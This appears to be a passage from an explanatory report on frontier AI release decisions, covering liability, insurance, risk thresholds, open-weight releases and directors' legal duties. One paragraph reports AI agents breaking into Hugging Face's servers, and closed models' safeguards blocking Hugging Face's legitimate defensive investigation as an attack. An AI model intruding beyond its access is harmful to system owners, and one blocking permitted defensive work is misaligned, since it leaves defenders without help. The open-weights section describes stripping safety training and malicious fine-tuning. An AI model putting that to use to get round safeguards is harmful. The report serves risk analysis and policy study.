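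This last case changes the decision only because the company has yet to pay $0.3 billion. A richer company with the same training bill would still do better to wait. The safest way to apply the argument of McAfee and colleagues is therefore to require anyone who raises past spending to name the future effect they have in mind and estimate it. The board can check a claim that the company would have to borrow, but the fact that it has already spent $2 billion is not a reason.

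### Whose losses does the company count?

The sums so far include only the company's own gains and losses, but an incident might do far more damage than the company could pay for. Suppose, in a second invented example, that a company worth $100 billion can make a profit of $3 billion by releasing a model that has a 2% chance of causing $600 billion of harm. The expected harm is $12 billion. But the owners cannot lose more than the company is worth, so their expected loss is 2% of $100 billion, or $2 billion. Releasing the model therefore gains them $1 billion on average, even though the expected harm is four times the profit.

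Lawyers call someone who can't pay the full damages they owe "judgment proof". *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of an electricity company with assets of $100 million that is considering building a nuclear plant. An accident could cause billions of dollars of damage, but the company will treat it as a $100 million loss, since that is the most it can pay. It may therefore build a plant it shouldn't, and once the plant is built, it may spend too little on making it safe.

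If x is the amount spent on safety, p(x) the chance of an accident given that spending, and h the harm, then the best x for everyone minimises x + p(x)h. A company that must pay for any accident it causes, but has assets of only a, will instead minimise x + p(x)a. When a is smaller than h, each dollar spent on safety saves the company less than it saves the public, so the company spends too little.

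Suppose the company in the second example waits three months, as in the first, and cuts the chance of disaster from 2% to 0.4%. This time the safeguards cost $1.2 billion and the delay costs $0.6 billion in earnings, for a total of $1.8 billion. The expected harm falls by $9.6 billion, so waiting is well worth it for the public, but the owners' expected loss falls by only $1.6 billion, from $2 billion to $0.4 billion. If the owners care only about money, they will release the model now.

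The owners might decide differently under a different liability rule. Under strict liability, which the example has assumed, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If a court would count the $1.2 billion safeguards as reasonable care, installing them would spare the owners the whole $2 billion expected loss instead of $1.6 billion of it, and $2 billion is more than the $1.8 billion cost of waiting. Shavell shows that a negligence rule can in this way lead companies to take proper care even when their assets are smaller than the harm they might do, though not when they have very few assets. MacMinn (2002) replies in *On the Judgment Proof Problem* that the comparison between the two rules depends on whether taking care costs money or only effort. For frontier models, a negligence rule also requires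 a court to decide what reasonable care was, though developers themselves disagree about it.

A larger company, worth say $1 trillion, could in principle pay the entire $600 billion, which would give its owners a reason to count all of the expected harm. But market value isn't cash, and an AI company's value would probably collapse after its model caused a disaster. The victims would also have to prove that the model caused the harm, which might be hard if the attackers had used several models and hidden the evidence.

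The company's accounts also leave out much of the good a model does. Someone who pays $20 a month for help worth $100 gains $80 that the developer doesn't receive, and if a scientist uses the model to find a new drug, most of the benefit goes to patients. Suppose users of the model in the second example would gain $15 billion more than they pay for it, or $12 billion if the release comes three months later. The full comparison, again with invented figures, is as follows.

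| In billions of dollars | Release now | Wait three months | Shelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's profit before any incident | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Owners' expected loss | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| **Result for the owners** | **1.0** | **0.8** | **0** |
| Users' gain beyond what they pay | 15.0 | 12.0 | 0 |
| Expected harm to everyone | 12.0 | 2.4 | 0 |
| **Result for everyone** | **6.0** | **10.8** | **0** |

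When users are counted, even an immediate release does more good than harm on average, so it would be an expensive mistake for the risk function to shelve the model to be safe. Waiting is still much better overall, but the owners still prefer to release immediately. The figures in a real table would be far less certain, especially in the last three rows, and the totals don't show that the people who gain may not be the people who are harmed.

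A chief risk officer whose job is to protect the company would approve an immediate release, based on the owners' result. Even an independent, well-informed and powerful officer could therefore let through a model that exposes the public to $12 billion of expected harm. A veto could prevent this only if the board required the risk function to count harm to outsiders and told it how much of that harm the company may risk.

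### Does insurance fill the gap?

In theory, insurance could make the company account for the losses it would otherwise leave out. An insurer that covered the full $600 billion would charge at least the expected harm of $12 billion, and the company would not pay $12 billion to earn $3 billion. It would either make the model safer or not release it.

But a company that could not pay for a disaster has little reason to insure against one, because five-sixths of that premium would cover harm its owners would never have had to pay for. Shavell concludes that such companies may sensibly buy too little insurance or none, so a government that wanted them to be insured might need to make insurance compulsory.

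Compulsory insurance may make a company less careful than it was without insurance if the insurer can't see what precautions it takes. The company then pays the same premium whatever it does and no longer has its own assets at stake. An insurer that can see the precautions can charge less for better safeguards, which gives the company a good reason to install them. But an insurer would find it much harder to judge whether a laboratory's red team had really tried to break a model than to check that a factory has sprinklers.

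A government could instead require a company to hold a minimum amount of assets before releasing a dangerous product. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that either requirement may shut out companies with few assets that ought to be allowed to operate. For example, a small developer might be able to afford the expected harm from its model, say $5 million, but not the $1 billion cost of a disaster.

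Insurers have been moving away from covering AI risks. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional exclusions that took effect in January 2026. The broadest removes cover for injury or damage arising from generative AI from a business's general liability policy. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, has drafted a wider exclusion for the policies that protect directors and professional firms. It would remove cover for claims arising from almost any use of AI.

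In 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began to offer a specialist policy, developed by a start-up called Armilla, for businesses that face claims because a chatbot or similar tool made mistakes. The policy helps companies that use AI more than those that build frontier models, and it covers ordinary errors rather than catastrophes.

Developers seldom publish the details of their own insurance. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained cover of up to $300 million for new risks from AI, although one of the newspaper's sources said the true figure was much lower. Even $300 million would be only 0.05% of the harm in the second example. Insurers can cope with many small, unrelated claims, but a fault in one widely used model could produce thousands of claims on the same day.

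### Setting a limit on harm to others

If neither the owners' interests nor an insurer will keep the risk down, the company needs a direct limit on the harm it might do to others. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) looked at how regulators in aviation, nuclear power, shipping and other industries set such limits, and what AI developers could learn from them. They use "risk threshold" to mean a risk tolerance that covers harm to society but not the company's own losses.

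The first step is to decide what the limit covers. A company might set one limit for deaths from cyberattacks and another for deaths from biological weapons, or a single limit for both. The narrower the category, the stricter the limit should be, because each category is only part of the total. American regulators of rocket launches used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers (debris, toxic gas and blast). They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, close to the previous total of 90 in a million.

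The limit also has to cover a defined period and area. A nuclear regulator can concentrate on people who live near the plant, but someone on another continent can misuse an AI model. A one-year period would suit a company's planning cycle, but it could miss the harm from a terrorist group that uses the model to begin work on a biological weapon and takes three years to finish it.

For dangers that already exist, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues would usually limit the extra risk that a model adds. They would state the limit in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The added risk depends on the baseline, which is hard to choose. If a rival already sells an equally dangerous model, a company can say that its own adds almost no risk. If companies may also count the models they expect rivals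 to release, each can use the others' expected releases to justify a reckless release of its own.

The next step is to choose the number. Regulators have done this by looking at the risks people accept in daily life, such as driving, by copying another industry, or by comparing costs and benefits. Copying is the most common method, and it has led many regulators to settle on a one-in-a-million chance of death a year for any one person. Regulators agree much less about accidents that kill many people at once. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, British limits for transporting dangerous substances treat a yearly chance of one in 10,000 as unacceptable, while Swiss limits for fixed installations and tunnels set that threshold at one in a billion. An AI company copying an established standard could therefore choose between limits that differ by a factor of 100,000.

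Comparing costs and benefits is more principled but hard to do well. Shipping regulators calculated the public benefit of aviation per life put at risk and applied the same ratio to ships, measuring benefit by industry revenue. Koessler and colleagues point out that this would work badly for AI because revenue does not measure benefits such as scientific discoveries.

Many industries set two limits on risk. A risk above the upper limit is unacceptable, however much it would cost to reduce. If a risk is below the lower limit, the company doesn't have to reduce it further. If it is between the two, the company must keep reducing it until the next safeguard would cost grossly more than it is worth. In British nuclear power, the upper limit for a member of the public is a one-in-10,000 chance of death per year, and the lower limit is one in a million.

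Suppose the company in the second example set its upper limit for the chance of a $600 billion disaster at 1% and its lower limit at 0.1%. (These figures are illustrative, and real limits for such a large disaster would surely be much lower.) An immediate release, with a 2% chance of disaster, would be forbidden. A release after three months, with a 0.4% chance, would fall between the limits. Suppose a further safeguard would halve that chance to 0.2%, preventing $1.2 billion of expected harm. The company would have to install it if it cost $0.5 billion. It might have to install it even at $1.5 billion, because that is more than the expected harm prevented but perhaps not grossly more.

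A company that sets its own risk limit is deciding how much danger strangers must live with. Campos and colleagues think regulators should make that choice through a democratic process, as the American aviation authority does for aircraft. Until regulators do, Campos and colleagues want developers to state their tolerances openly, consult the public, and explain any large departure from what other industries accept. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung agree that regulators have the best claim to set the limits.

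### Why the probabilities are so uncertain

A limit is useful only if someone can tell whether an AI model exceeds it. Airlines have records of many millions of flights, but nobody has a long record of disasters caused by frontier models, so estimates must rely on expert judgement and on models of how a disaster might happen. These methods are weakest for rare, extreme events, and they cannot include dangers no one has thought of.

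The necessary facts are also split between developers and governments. Koessler and colleagues note that developers know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments know more about terrorist groups and weak points in a country's defences. A developer may estimate quite accurately how much a model would help an attacker but have little idea how many attackers there are.

Two years later, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) still found no stable scientific consensus in the field, because the technology was changing so quickly. It listed estimating likelihood and deciding what risk to accept among the areas with unsolved problems.

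A numerical limit also gives people a reason to produce low numbers. If 1% is the most the company will accept, a product team with an estimate of 1.3% can revise its assumptions until the estimate falls to 0.9%, and each revision may seem reasonable. One remedy is to split the question between assessors who do not see the whole calculation. For a biological attack, one could estimate how much the model helps someone plan it, another how much it helps them obtain the materials, and a third how much it helps them release the weapon. An assessor who does not know the other figures will find it harder to nudge the total below the limit. Outside assessors could help for the same reason.

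Because the estimates are so unreliable, Koessler and colleagues advise against basing a release decision on them alone. They would mainly use a risk threshold earlier, to decide which capabilities should trigger stronger safeguards, since testers can measure what a model does more reliably than they can predict what criminals will do with it. The estimate would still count in the final decision, and if it exceeded the threshold, the company might have to run more tests or inform its board or a regulator, who could have the power to veto the release.

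## Does publishing a model's weights call for a stricter test?

Publishing a model's weights usually calls for a stricter test, because the company can't correct a bad decision afterwards the way it can with hosted access. The best argument for an easier test is that one more open-weight model may add little danger when people can already download others that are just as capable.

### Why a risk officer would treat it as a separate decision

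A model's weights are hard to recall, as Meta found in 2023. It offered its first Llama model only to researchers who applied for access, but the whole model leaked online within weeks. Goldman (2024), in *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama*, reports that Meta sent takedown requests to websites that had posted the model but failed to contain it.

The same flaw is much more dangerous in a model that the company can't withdraw. Suppose, for illustration, that a flaw gives criminals a 6% chance per year of causing a disaster. If the company hosts the model, notices the flaw after a month and ends access, the chance of a disaster is about 0.5%. If it has published the weights, the 6% risk recurs every year and comes to about 17% over three years. Defenders might lower that risk by fixing the weakness the criminals exploit, but the company can't control whether they do.

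A company that publishes a model's weights also can't see how people use the model. In 2026 Anthropic revealed that people had used its model Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* notes that Anthropic could discover this partly because it oversees the system Claude runs on. Anthropic banned the accounts and used what it learned to improve its safeguards. The developer of an open-weight model would probably hear about such misuse from the police or the news.

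Users can also remove the safeguards. Transformer's 2024 article *Meta's AI 'safeguards' are an elaborate fiction* cites a study in which removing Llama 2's safety training cost just $200. Many people can simply download a model that someone else has altered. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, count thousands of "uncensored" versions of advanced models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. People can trick hosted models into answering forbidden questions too, but the developer can block each trick it learns of.

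Some safeguards survive publication better than others. When Meta launched Muse Spark in April 2026, it said the model refused to help with biological and chemical weapons because the company had filtered the training data, trained the model to refuse, and added guardrails to the surrounding system. If Meta published the weights, they would not include the guardrails, and a user could undo the refusal training. The filtering would be the hardest to reverse, because the user would have to supply knowledge that the model had never learned.

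A risk officer deciding whether to release a model's weights can't rely on tests of the hosted version. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* leaves out malicious fine-tuning, in which an attacker trains a model further to make it more dangerous, because Muse Spark's users had no access to the weights. That was reasonable for hosted access, but a test of malicious fine-tuning may be the most important one to run before an open-weight release.

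Publishing the weights earns the company little direct income to offset these dangers, because anyone with suitable computers can run the model for free and other companies can sell access to it. In the earlier example, a model earned $3 billion and had a 2% chance of costing the company $60 billion. If the company published the weights instead and earned only $0.1 billion from support contracts, it would lose $1.1 billion on average, even if the risk stayed the same. The business case for publishing therefore has to depend on indirect gains.

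### What Meta hoped to gain

In the summer of 2023, Meta's leaders debated whether to publish the weights of Llama 2. Some executives feared legal trouble if someone used the model for hacking, and it was unclear how Meta could charge customers who were used to a free product. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive and controlling shareholder, consulted people on all sides and then decided himself. Meta published the weights that July.

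A year later, Zuckerberg explained in a post how openness would benefit Meta. Meta earns most of its money from advertising in apps such as Facebook and Instagram, so unlike OpenAI, it does not depend on selling access to models. Economists would call AI a complement to these apps because it makes them more valuable. If free models push down the price of AI, Meta can improve its apps more cheaply, while its rivals lose revenue.

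Zuckerberg also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor. Apple and Google control the app stores where most people get Meta's apps, and both have imposed rules that Meta dislikes. A company that relied on a rival's closed AI model might end up in the same position.

Outside developers can also improve an open model at little cost to Meta. Shweta Khajuria, an analyst at Wolfe Research, told Goldman that this had helped Meta catch up with its rivals sooner, and that openness would help it attract talented staff.

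These gains are hard to measure. Abhishek Nagaraj, a business professor at Berkeley, found the decision "hard to justify" on purely economic grounds. A board should still request an estimate of each gain and ask whether publishing a smaller or older model would bring much the same gains. The business case is much weaker for OpenAI and Anthropic, which would be giving away their main product.

### How much danger does one more open model add?

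Supporters of an open-weight release often argue that its marginal risk is low. Marginal risk is the chance of harm if the company publishes the model, minus the chance if it doesn't.

Suppose criminals using today's open-weight models have a 3% chance per year of carrying out a catastrophic attack. If a company publishes another model that is no more capable, the chance might rise to 3.1% because some criminals find the new model easier to use. Withholding it would prevent little harm and deprive everyone else of a useful product. But if the existing models gave criminals only a 0.5% chance and the new one raised it to 3%, the company would be responsible for most of the danger. The argument for publishing is therefore strong when similar models are already in circulation, but not when the model is the first to reach a dangerous capability.

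A model whose weights may be published should be compared with models that criminals can already use. A closed model with the same abilities is less useful to them, because its developer can refuse requests and ban accounts. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, from August 2026, puts the best closed models about six months ahead of the best open ones. A company that published the weights of a leading model could therefore give criminals new abilities months before they would otherwise get them.

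The argument also fails if every company uses it. Suppose ten companies publish models one after another, and each model makes a successful attack 10% more likely than the previous best open model did. Each company can truthfully say that its release added little, but together they have multiplied the risk by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. To avoid this, a company could compare its model with those available on a fixed date, or limit the total risk as well as the increase.

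### OpenAI's open-weight model of 2025

In 2025 OpenAI prepared to publish its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019. In June its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release until later in the summer, saying that the researchers had made an unexpected advance. In July he postponed it again to allow more safety tests, and pointed out that OpenAI could not take the weights back once they were out. The company published the model, gpt-oss, on 5 August.

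OpenAI's tests simulated a capable attacker. Researchers trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web to see how much it could help with biological weapons. They also trained it on exercises in breaking into computer systems to see how good it could become at hacking. They then compared the results with those of other models.

Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below "High" in its safety framework. gpt-oss may have been slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models. OpenAI concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models, and released it.

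Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI was measuring against a standard that keeps changing, under its own rules and without outside oversight. The first objection applies to the comparison with other open-weight models, which will look more dangerous each year. It applies less to the "High" level, which does not rise when a rival publishes a model. Outside experts did review OpenAI's methods, but OpenAI alone made the decision.

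OpenAI tested gpt-oss on the assumption that someone would remove its safeguards, so the hundreds of versions people have since made without them do not undermine the company's conclusion. A more serious worry is that attackers may have years to find better training methods than the ones OpenAI's researchers used in a few weeks.

Within weeks of the release of gpt-oss, the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. An OpenAI risk officer who blocked gpt-oss might therefore have delayed the spread of these capabilities only briefly. But nobody could have been sure of that in advance, and a company that relaxes its test because its rivals are careless helps make careless releases normal.

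### The open-weights letter of July 2026

On 24 July 2026, a group of companies led by Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta signed a three-page open letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". They urged the American government not to rush into restricting models that people can download. According to Fast Company Middle East's *The AI industry is rallying around open models*, the number of signatories doubled to 50 within a day. OpenAI and Google were among the new ones.

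The letter acknowledges that open-weight models carry "real and distinct risks" but argues against prohibiting them. It says that openness gives more people access to advanced AI and lets more people find and fix weaknesses. It also argues that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use.

A recent incident supports the last point. When OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face tried to investigate using closed models, including Anthropic's. CBS News reports that the models' safeguards classified the investigation as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models instead. But this argument is stronger for hacking than for biological weapons. A defender who finds a flaw in software may be able to repair it the same day, while developing a new vaccine takes much longer.

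Many supporters of openness also want to prevent a few companies or governments from controlling AI. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, a think tank, considers this the clearest argument for open models, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Zuckerberg said in August that centralisation worried him more than any of the specific risks other people discuss. Platformer replied that he was overlooking the danger of people losing control of AI altogether. Wider distribution would not prevent that, and it would make a dangerous model harder to shut down.

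Anthropic did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote a few days later that the company had never sought to ban open-weight models. He wanted the government to keep the most powerful chips out of China and to punish foreign developers that train on large amounts of output from Western models. Anthropic also argues that more capable open models should face stronger safety tests, as eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against 'Closed' AI* (2026) notes.

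Astral Codex Ten calls Anthropic's position ambiguous. Anthropic said it supported open-weight models without dangerous capabilities, but the industry expected open models to become dangerously good at hacking within a year. In late September Anthropic published a report arguing that this had already happened. According to the report, GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August, posed a major risk of cyberattacks.

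Both sides have commercial interests. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. But the letter is about what governments should forbid, whereas a risk officer has to judge one model at a time. OpenAI signed the letter while keeping its most capable models closed. A company can oppose a ban and still decide, without contradicting itself, that a particular model is too dangerous to publish.

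### Muse Spark

Zuckerberg had long allowed for exceptions to Meta's policy of openness. According to Fortune (2025), he said in 2024 that it might not be safe to publish a model after a significant change in what AI could do. Meta made an exception for Muse Spark, which it launched on 8 April 2026. The public could use the model through Meta's app and website, and selected developers could connect their own software to it, but Meta did not publish the weights.

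In Meta's tests, Muse Spark did substantially better than human experts at solving problems in laboratory work. Meta could not rule out that the model would substantially help someone make chemical or biological weapons if released without safeguards, so it rated the unprotected model "high risk". It rated the risk from the model with safeguards "moderate or lower". Those safeguards included watching for suspicious patterns in users' behaviour over time, which Meta could not have done if it had published the weights.

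Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, told Bloomberg that the model had triggered several high-risk areas early in training, particularly in biology. Telecom Live's *Meta's highest paid employee Alexandr Wang 'admits' the company's previous AI policy* gives this as the reason Meta kept the model closed. Money may also have mattered, since The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* points out that Meta's enormous spending on AI had to start paying for itself. Safety and profit both favoured keeping the weights private, so the decision doesn't show which Meta would have put first.

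The marginal-risk argument would have been inconclusive in April. Meta compared Muse Spark with three unnamed open-weight models on tasks that an attacker might struggle with. Higher scores mean greater capability.

| Meta's test | Muse Spark | Open model A | Open model B | Open model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
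| Carrying out an attack | 92.0 | 92.0 | 62.0 | 33.0 |

Anyone could already download a model that did as well as Muse Spark on two of the three tests. But Muse Spark was clearly ahead on chemical threats, so publishing its weights might have added a new danger. A product team could have used this table to argue for publishing the weights, and a risk officer could have used it to argue against.

Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, which covers an updated version from July, again rated the model "high risk" before safeguards. On 10 August, however, Meta returned to open releases with Muse Glimmer, a much smaller model with 30 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). It can run on a personal computer with a single graphics card. Zuckerberg also promised to publish a version of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. Axios' *Zuckerberg* reports that he promised to let Meta's board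 approve the safety criteria for releases as well.

Meta released the promised weights on 15 October as Muse Spark Open. The model has 816 billion parameters and can run across two high-end Apple desktop computers. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026) reports that Meta gave it extra safety training because others would be able to modify it. Meta also said the model had met release criteria derived from the company's safety framework.

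The extra training can't fully explain why Meta changed its mind, since users may be able to remove it. But the model was also no longer Meta's most advanced, because the company had recently launched Muse Wonder, which it kept closed. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* cites Wang as saying that Meta generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons.

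Open-weight competitors had also improved. Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026) reported Meta's own figures for a coding test, on which Muse Spark Open scored 76.4 and Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 85. And if Anthropic was right about GLM-5.3, criminals could already download a dangerous hacking tool. Both points strengthen the marginal-risk argument about hacking, but they don't bear on biological weapons, which had been Meta's main concern in April.

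Meta also had commercial reasons to publish. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* argues that the cost of running AI had surged and that businesses wanted more control over the models they used. Constantin's *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act rewards this mix of open and closed models by exempting open-source ones. The exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risks.

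To approve this release, a risk officer would have needed evidence that Muse Spark Open could not substantially help someone make a weapon even after hostile fine-tuning, or that criminals could already get equal help elsewhere. Meta had at least been able to see how people tried to misuse the Muse Spark family during six months of hosted access. A risk officer could require such a trial before any open-weight release, although failed attempts to misuse a model with safeguards are weak evidence of what people could do if the safeguards were removed.

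## What does the law require of directors who approve a release?

American company law strongly protects directors who approve a risky release after an informed discussion, even if the release ends in disaster. Directors face more legal risk if they have no regular way to hear about safety problems, or if they knowingly let the company break the law. Recent statutes on frontier AI add to the laws that a careless release might break, but none requires a company to have a risk officer with a veto.

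### The business judgment rule

Many large American companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company, are incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law governs their directors' duties wherever their staff work. Directors owe the company a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves properly before they decide, and a duty of loyalty, which requires them to act in good faith for the company's benefit rather than their own.

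When shareholders challenge a decision, the court starts from the business judgment rule, a presumption that the directors were informed, acted in good faith and honestly believed the decision was best for the company. The shareholders have to disprove this. If the directors followed a rational process and considered the important information they could reasonably get, the court does not ask whether they were right. *In re Citigroup Inc. Shareholder Derivative Litigation* (Chandler, 2009), a ruling of Delaware's Court of Chancery, gives two reasons for this restraint. People who know how a decision turned out tend to exaggerate how predictable the result was, and a board that judged a risk correctly may still have been unlucky.

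Shareholders must prove gross negligence to show a breach of the duty of care, and in Delaware company law gross negligence is close to recklessness. Even under this lenient test, the Delaware Supreme Court ruled in 1985 against the directors of Trans Union, a railcar leasing company, who had agreed to sell the business after a two-hour meeting without seeing any documents on its value. Delaware responded by letting companies adopt charter provisions that spare directors from paying damages for careless decisions. Citigroup had such a provision, as most large companies do.

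These provisions do not cover disloyalty or bad faith, so shareholders who sued over a disastrous AI release would usually need to show that the directors had acted in bad faith. One way to do that is to argue that the directors breached their oversight duty.

### How the oversight duty developed

In 1963 the Delaware Supreme Court considered the case of Allis-Chalmers, a manufacturer whose employees had broken antitrust law. It held that directors had no duty to run "a corporate system of espionage" to find wrongdoing they had no reason to suspect. For the next three decades, directors could reasonably think they were safe from liability as long as nobody reported wrongdoing to them.

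The Caremark case of 1996 changed what the law requires of directors. Caremark, a health-care company, paid about $250 million after the authorities accused it of paying doctors to refer patients, which federal law forbids. Its shareholders argued that the directors should have known. The court approved a settlement because it thought the claim was weak, but it also said that directors must try in good faith to make sure information about legal compliance reaches them. They would be liable only for a "sustained or systematic failure" to do so.

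The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this standard in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). AmSouth, a bank, had paid $50 million in penalties because its staff failed to report suspicious transactions. The court held that directors breach the oversight duty if they set up no reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore it. Either way, they must have known that they were not doing their job. AmSouth's directors won because the bank had a reasonable reporting system, even though it had failed in this instance. The court also ruled that a breach of the oversight duty is a breach of the duty of loyalty, so a charter provision cannot excuse it.

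For years almost every oversight claim failed before trial. Then the Delaware Supreme Court revived one against the directors of Blue Bell, a company that made only ice cream. According to the complaint, which the court had to take as true at that stage, inspectors had found faults in Blue Bell's factories since 2009, including condensation dripping into cartons. Ten tests for listeria, a dangerous bacterium, were positive in 2014. Managers knew about the results, but there is no mention of listeria in the minutes of that year's board meetings. In 2015 an outbreak killed three people, and the company recalled all its products and laid off more than a third of its workers.

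A lower court had dismissed the claim because Blue Bell did have monitoring and the shareholders seemed to be complaining only that it had worked badly. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019) reversed that decision because the monitoring had stopped at management. The board had no committee for food safety, set aside no regular time to discuss it, and did not require managers to report on it. An AI company could make the same mistake if its researchers tested every model thoroughly but its directors heard about the results only when the chief executive chose to mention them.

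The ruling allowed the claim to proceed but did not find the directors liable. The trial, the first of an oversight claim, ended in late March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026). The article predicted that the directors would very probably win, although their testimony about the company's reporting system had "raised the court's eyebrows".

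Boeing's directors faced a similar claim after two 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In September 2021 the court let most of the case continue, according to The D&O Diary (2021), a blog on directors' liability. The court found that the shareholders had plausibly alleged that the board had no mechanism for overseeing safety before the first crash and that it ignored warnings between the two crashes. Two months later the parties agreed to settle for $237.5 million. The settlement also required Boeing to create a board committee on aircraft safety, make sure at least three directors had relevant expertise, and separate the jobs of chief executive and chair.

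A chief risk officer has similar duties. In January 2023 the Court of Chancery considered a claim by McDonald's shareholders that David Fairhurst, the head of human resources, had ignored sexual harassment across the company. As the law firm McCarter & English explains, the court held that officers owe an oversight duty similar to that of directors. Boards depend on information from the people who run the company day to day, so an officer who sees a serious problem within their area of responsibility has to deal with it or report it upwards. A chief risk officer who knowingly hid an alarming test result from the board could be in breach of this duty.

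The McDonald's shareholders still lost. The law firm Goodwin (2023) reports that the court dismissed the claims against the directors on 1 March. Another law firm, Duane Morris (2023), reports that the court dismissed the claims against Fairhurst later that month.

### When a known risk turns out badly

Citigroup's shareholders tried to hold its directors liable under the oversight duty for taking a bad financial risk. By November 2007 the bank had about $55 billion of direct exposure to American subprime mortgages (loans to people with weak credit). It wrote off $18.1 billion in the last quarter of that year. The shareholders listed warnings they said the directors had ignored, beginning with the economist Paul Krugman's 2005 newspaper column about a housing bubble.

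Chandler dismissed these claims. Earlier oversight cases had concerned employees who broke the law, whereas Citigroup's directors had misjudged a market. Companies earn returns by taking risks, and directors would take too few if they had to pay for every large loss. The ruling left open whether directors might be liable in some cases for failing to watch a business risk, but it set an extremely high burden of proof.

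A second Boeing case shows that this protection can hold even when lives are at stake. In January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew off a 737 MAX at 15,000 feet because workers had removed four bolts and not put them back. Eight people had minor injuries. Shareholders sued again, and this time they lost.

*In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026) differed from the 2021 case mainly because the board now had a working oversight system. It discussed aircraft safety at every meeting, and its new safety committee met at least 23 times in two and a half years. The shareholders listed 95 pages of problems that managers had reported to the directors, and called almost all of them red flags. The court rejected this, partly because it would turn thorough reporting into evidence of disloyalty. To count as a red flag, a warning must reach the directors, require action so clearly that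 ignoring it implies bad faith, and be closely related to the harm that follows. Many of the reports concerned ordinary business risks, such as an inexperienced workforce.

One group of reports came closer to supporting the shareholders' claim. Boeing's staff had been wrongly certifying that they had completed manufacturing steps, and in 2023 managers told the board that two years of work on the problem had "not yet show[n] meaningful improvement", but the directors were entitled to let the managers keep trying. The shareholders also complained that the board had set production targets too high to meet safely, but the targets were not themselves illegal, and the company had sometimes delayed them.

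*Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, a law firm memo by Yim, Cohen and colleagues, contrasts the Boeing ruling with a 2025 case about Regions Bank. The bank's board had learned of unlawful practices and allegedly let them continue for a year and a half while the bank looked for ways to replace the revenue. The court allowed the claim to proceed because directors may not put profit ahead of obeying the law. Yim and colleagues see the Boeing ruling as a return to a stricter view of what shareholders must show, though they acknowledge that its facts were more favourable to the directors.

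### Applying these cases to an AI release

In the earlier example, an imaginary developer's board had set a tolerance of a 1% yearly chance of a major cyberattack, and the chief risk officer objected to a public launch after estimating its risk at 1.8%. Suppose the directors had read the objection, questioned both sides, raised the tolerance to 2% and approved the launch, and criminals had then used the model to do $500 million of damage. The directors would probably not be liable, because they had weighed the available information and accepted a known risk, as Citigroup's board had, and nothing obliged them to take their risk officer's advice.

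The directors would be in a much weaker position if the board had never asked for safety reports and had first heard about the model's hacking skills from the news, which would resemble Blue Bell. They would also be in trouble if they had approved the launch after the chief risk officer told them it would break the law, because no business reason excuses a knowing violation.

A written objection that the risk is too high can therefore protect directors by helping to show that they made an informed choice, but an objection that the company has skipped a test required by law can expose them to liability, because it is evidence that they knew. A board that wanted only to avoid liability could satisfy Delaware law by considering its risk officer's advice carefully, even if it then rejected that advice on every question of judgement.

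Lawyers call a risk "mission critical" when it is so central to a company that the board must oversee it directly. AI safety is probably mission critical at a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI, which sells little except AI and, like Blue Bell, depends on customers trusting its main product. The argument is weaker for Meta, which earns most of its money from advertising. But Boeing's history suggests that a risk can be mission critical even at a company with several kinds of products, since Boeing makes military and space equipment as well as airliners.

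The strongest argument against treating AI safety like safety at Blue Bell and Boeing is that both companies also worked under detailed safety regulations. If no law limits the danger a model may pose, releasing it looks more like Citigroup's mortgage investments. This argument has weakened as governments have passed laws on frontier AI. Yim and colleagues also advise boards to pay closer attention to a warning when it concerns human life and not only money. Directors must make an honest effort to monitor even a mission-critical risk, but they are not required to succeed.

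### Who can sue, and what public benefit status changes

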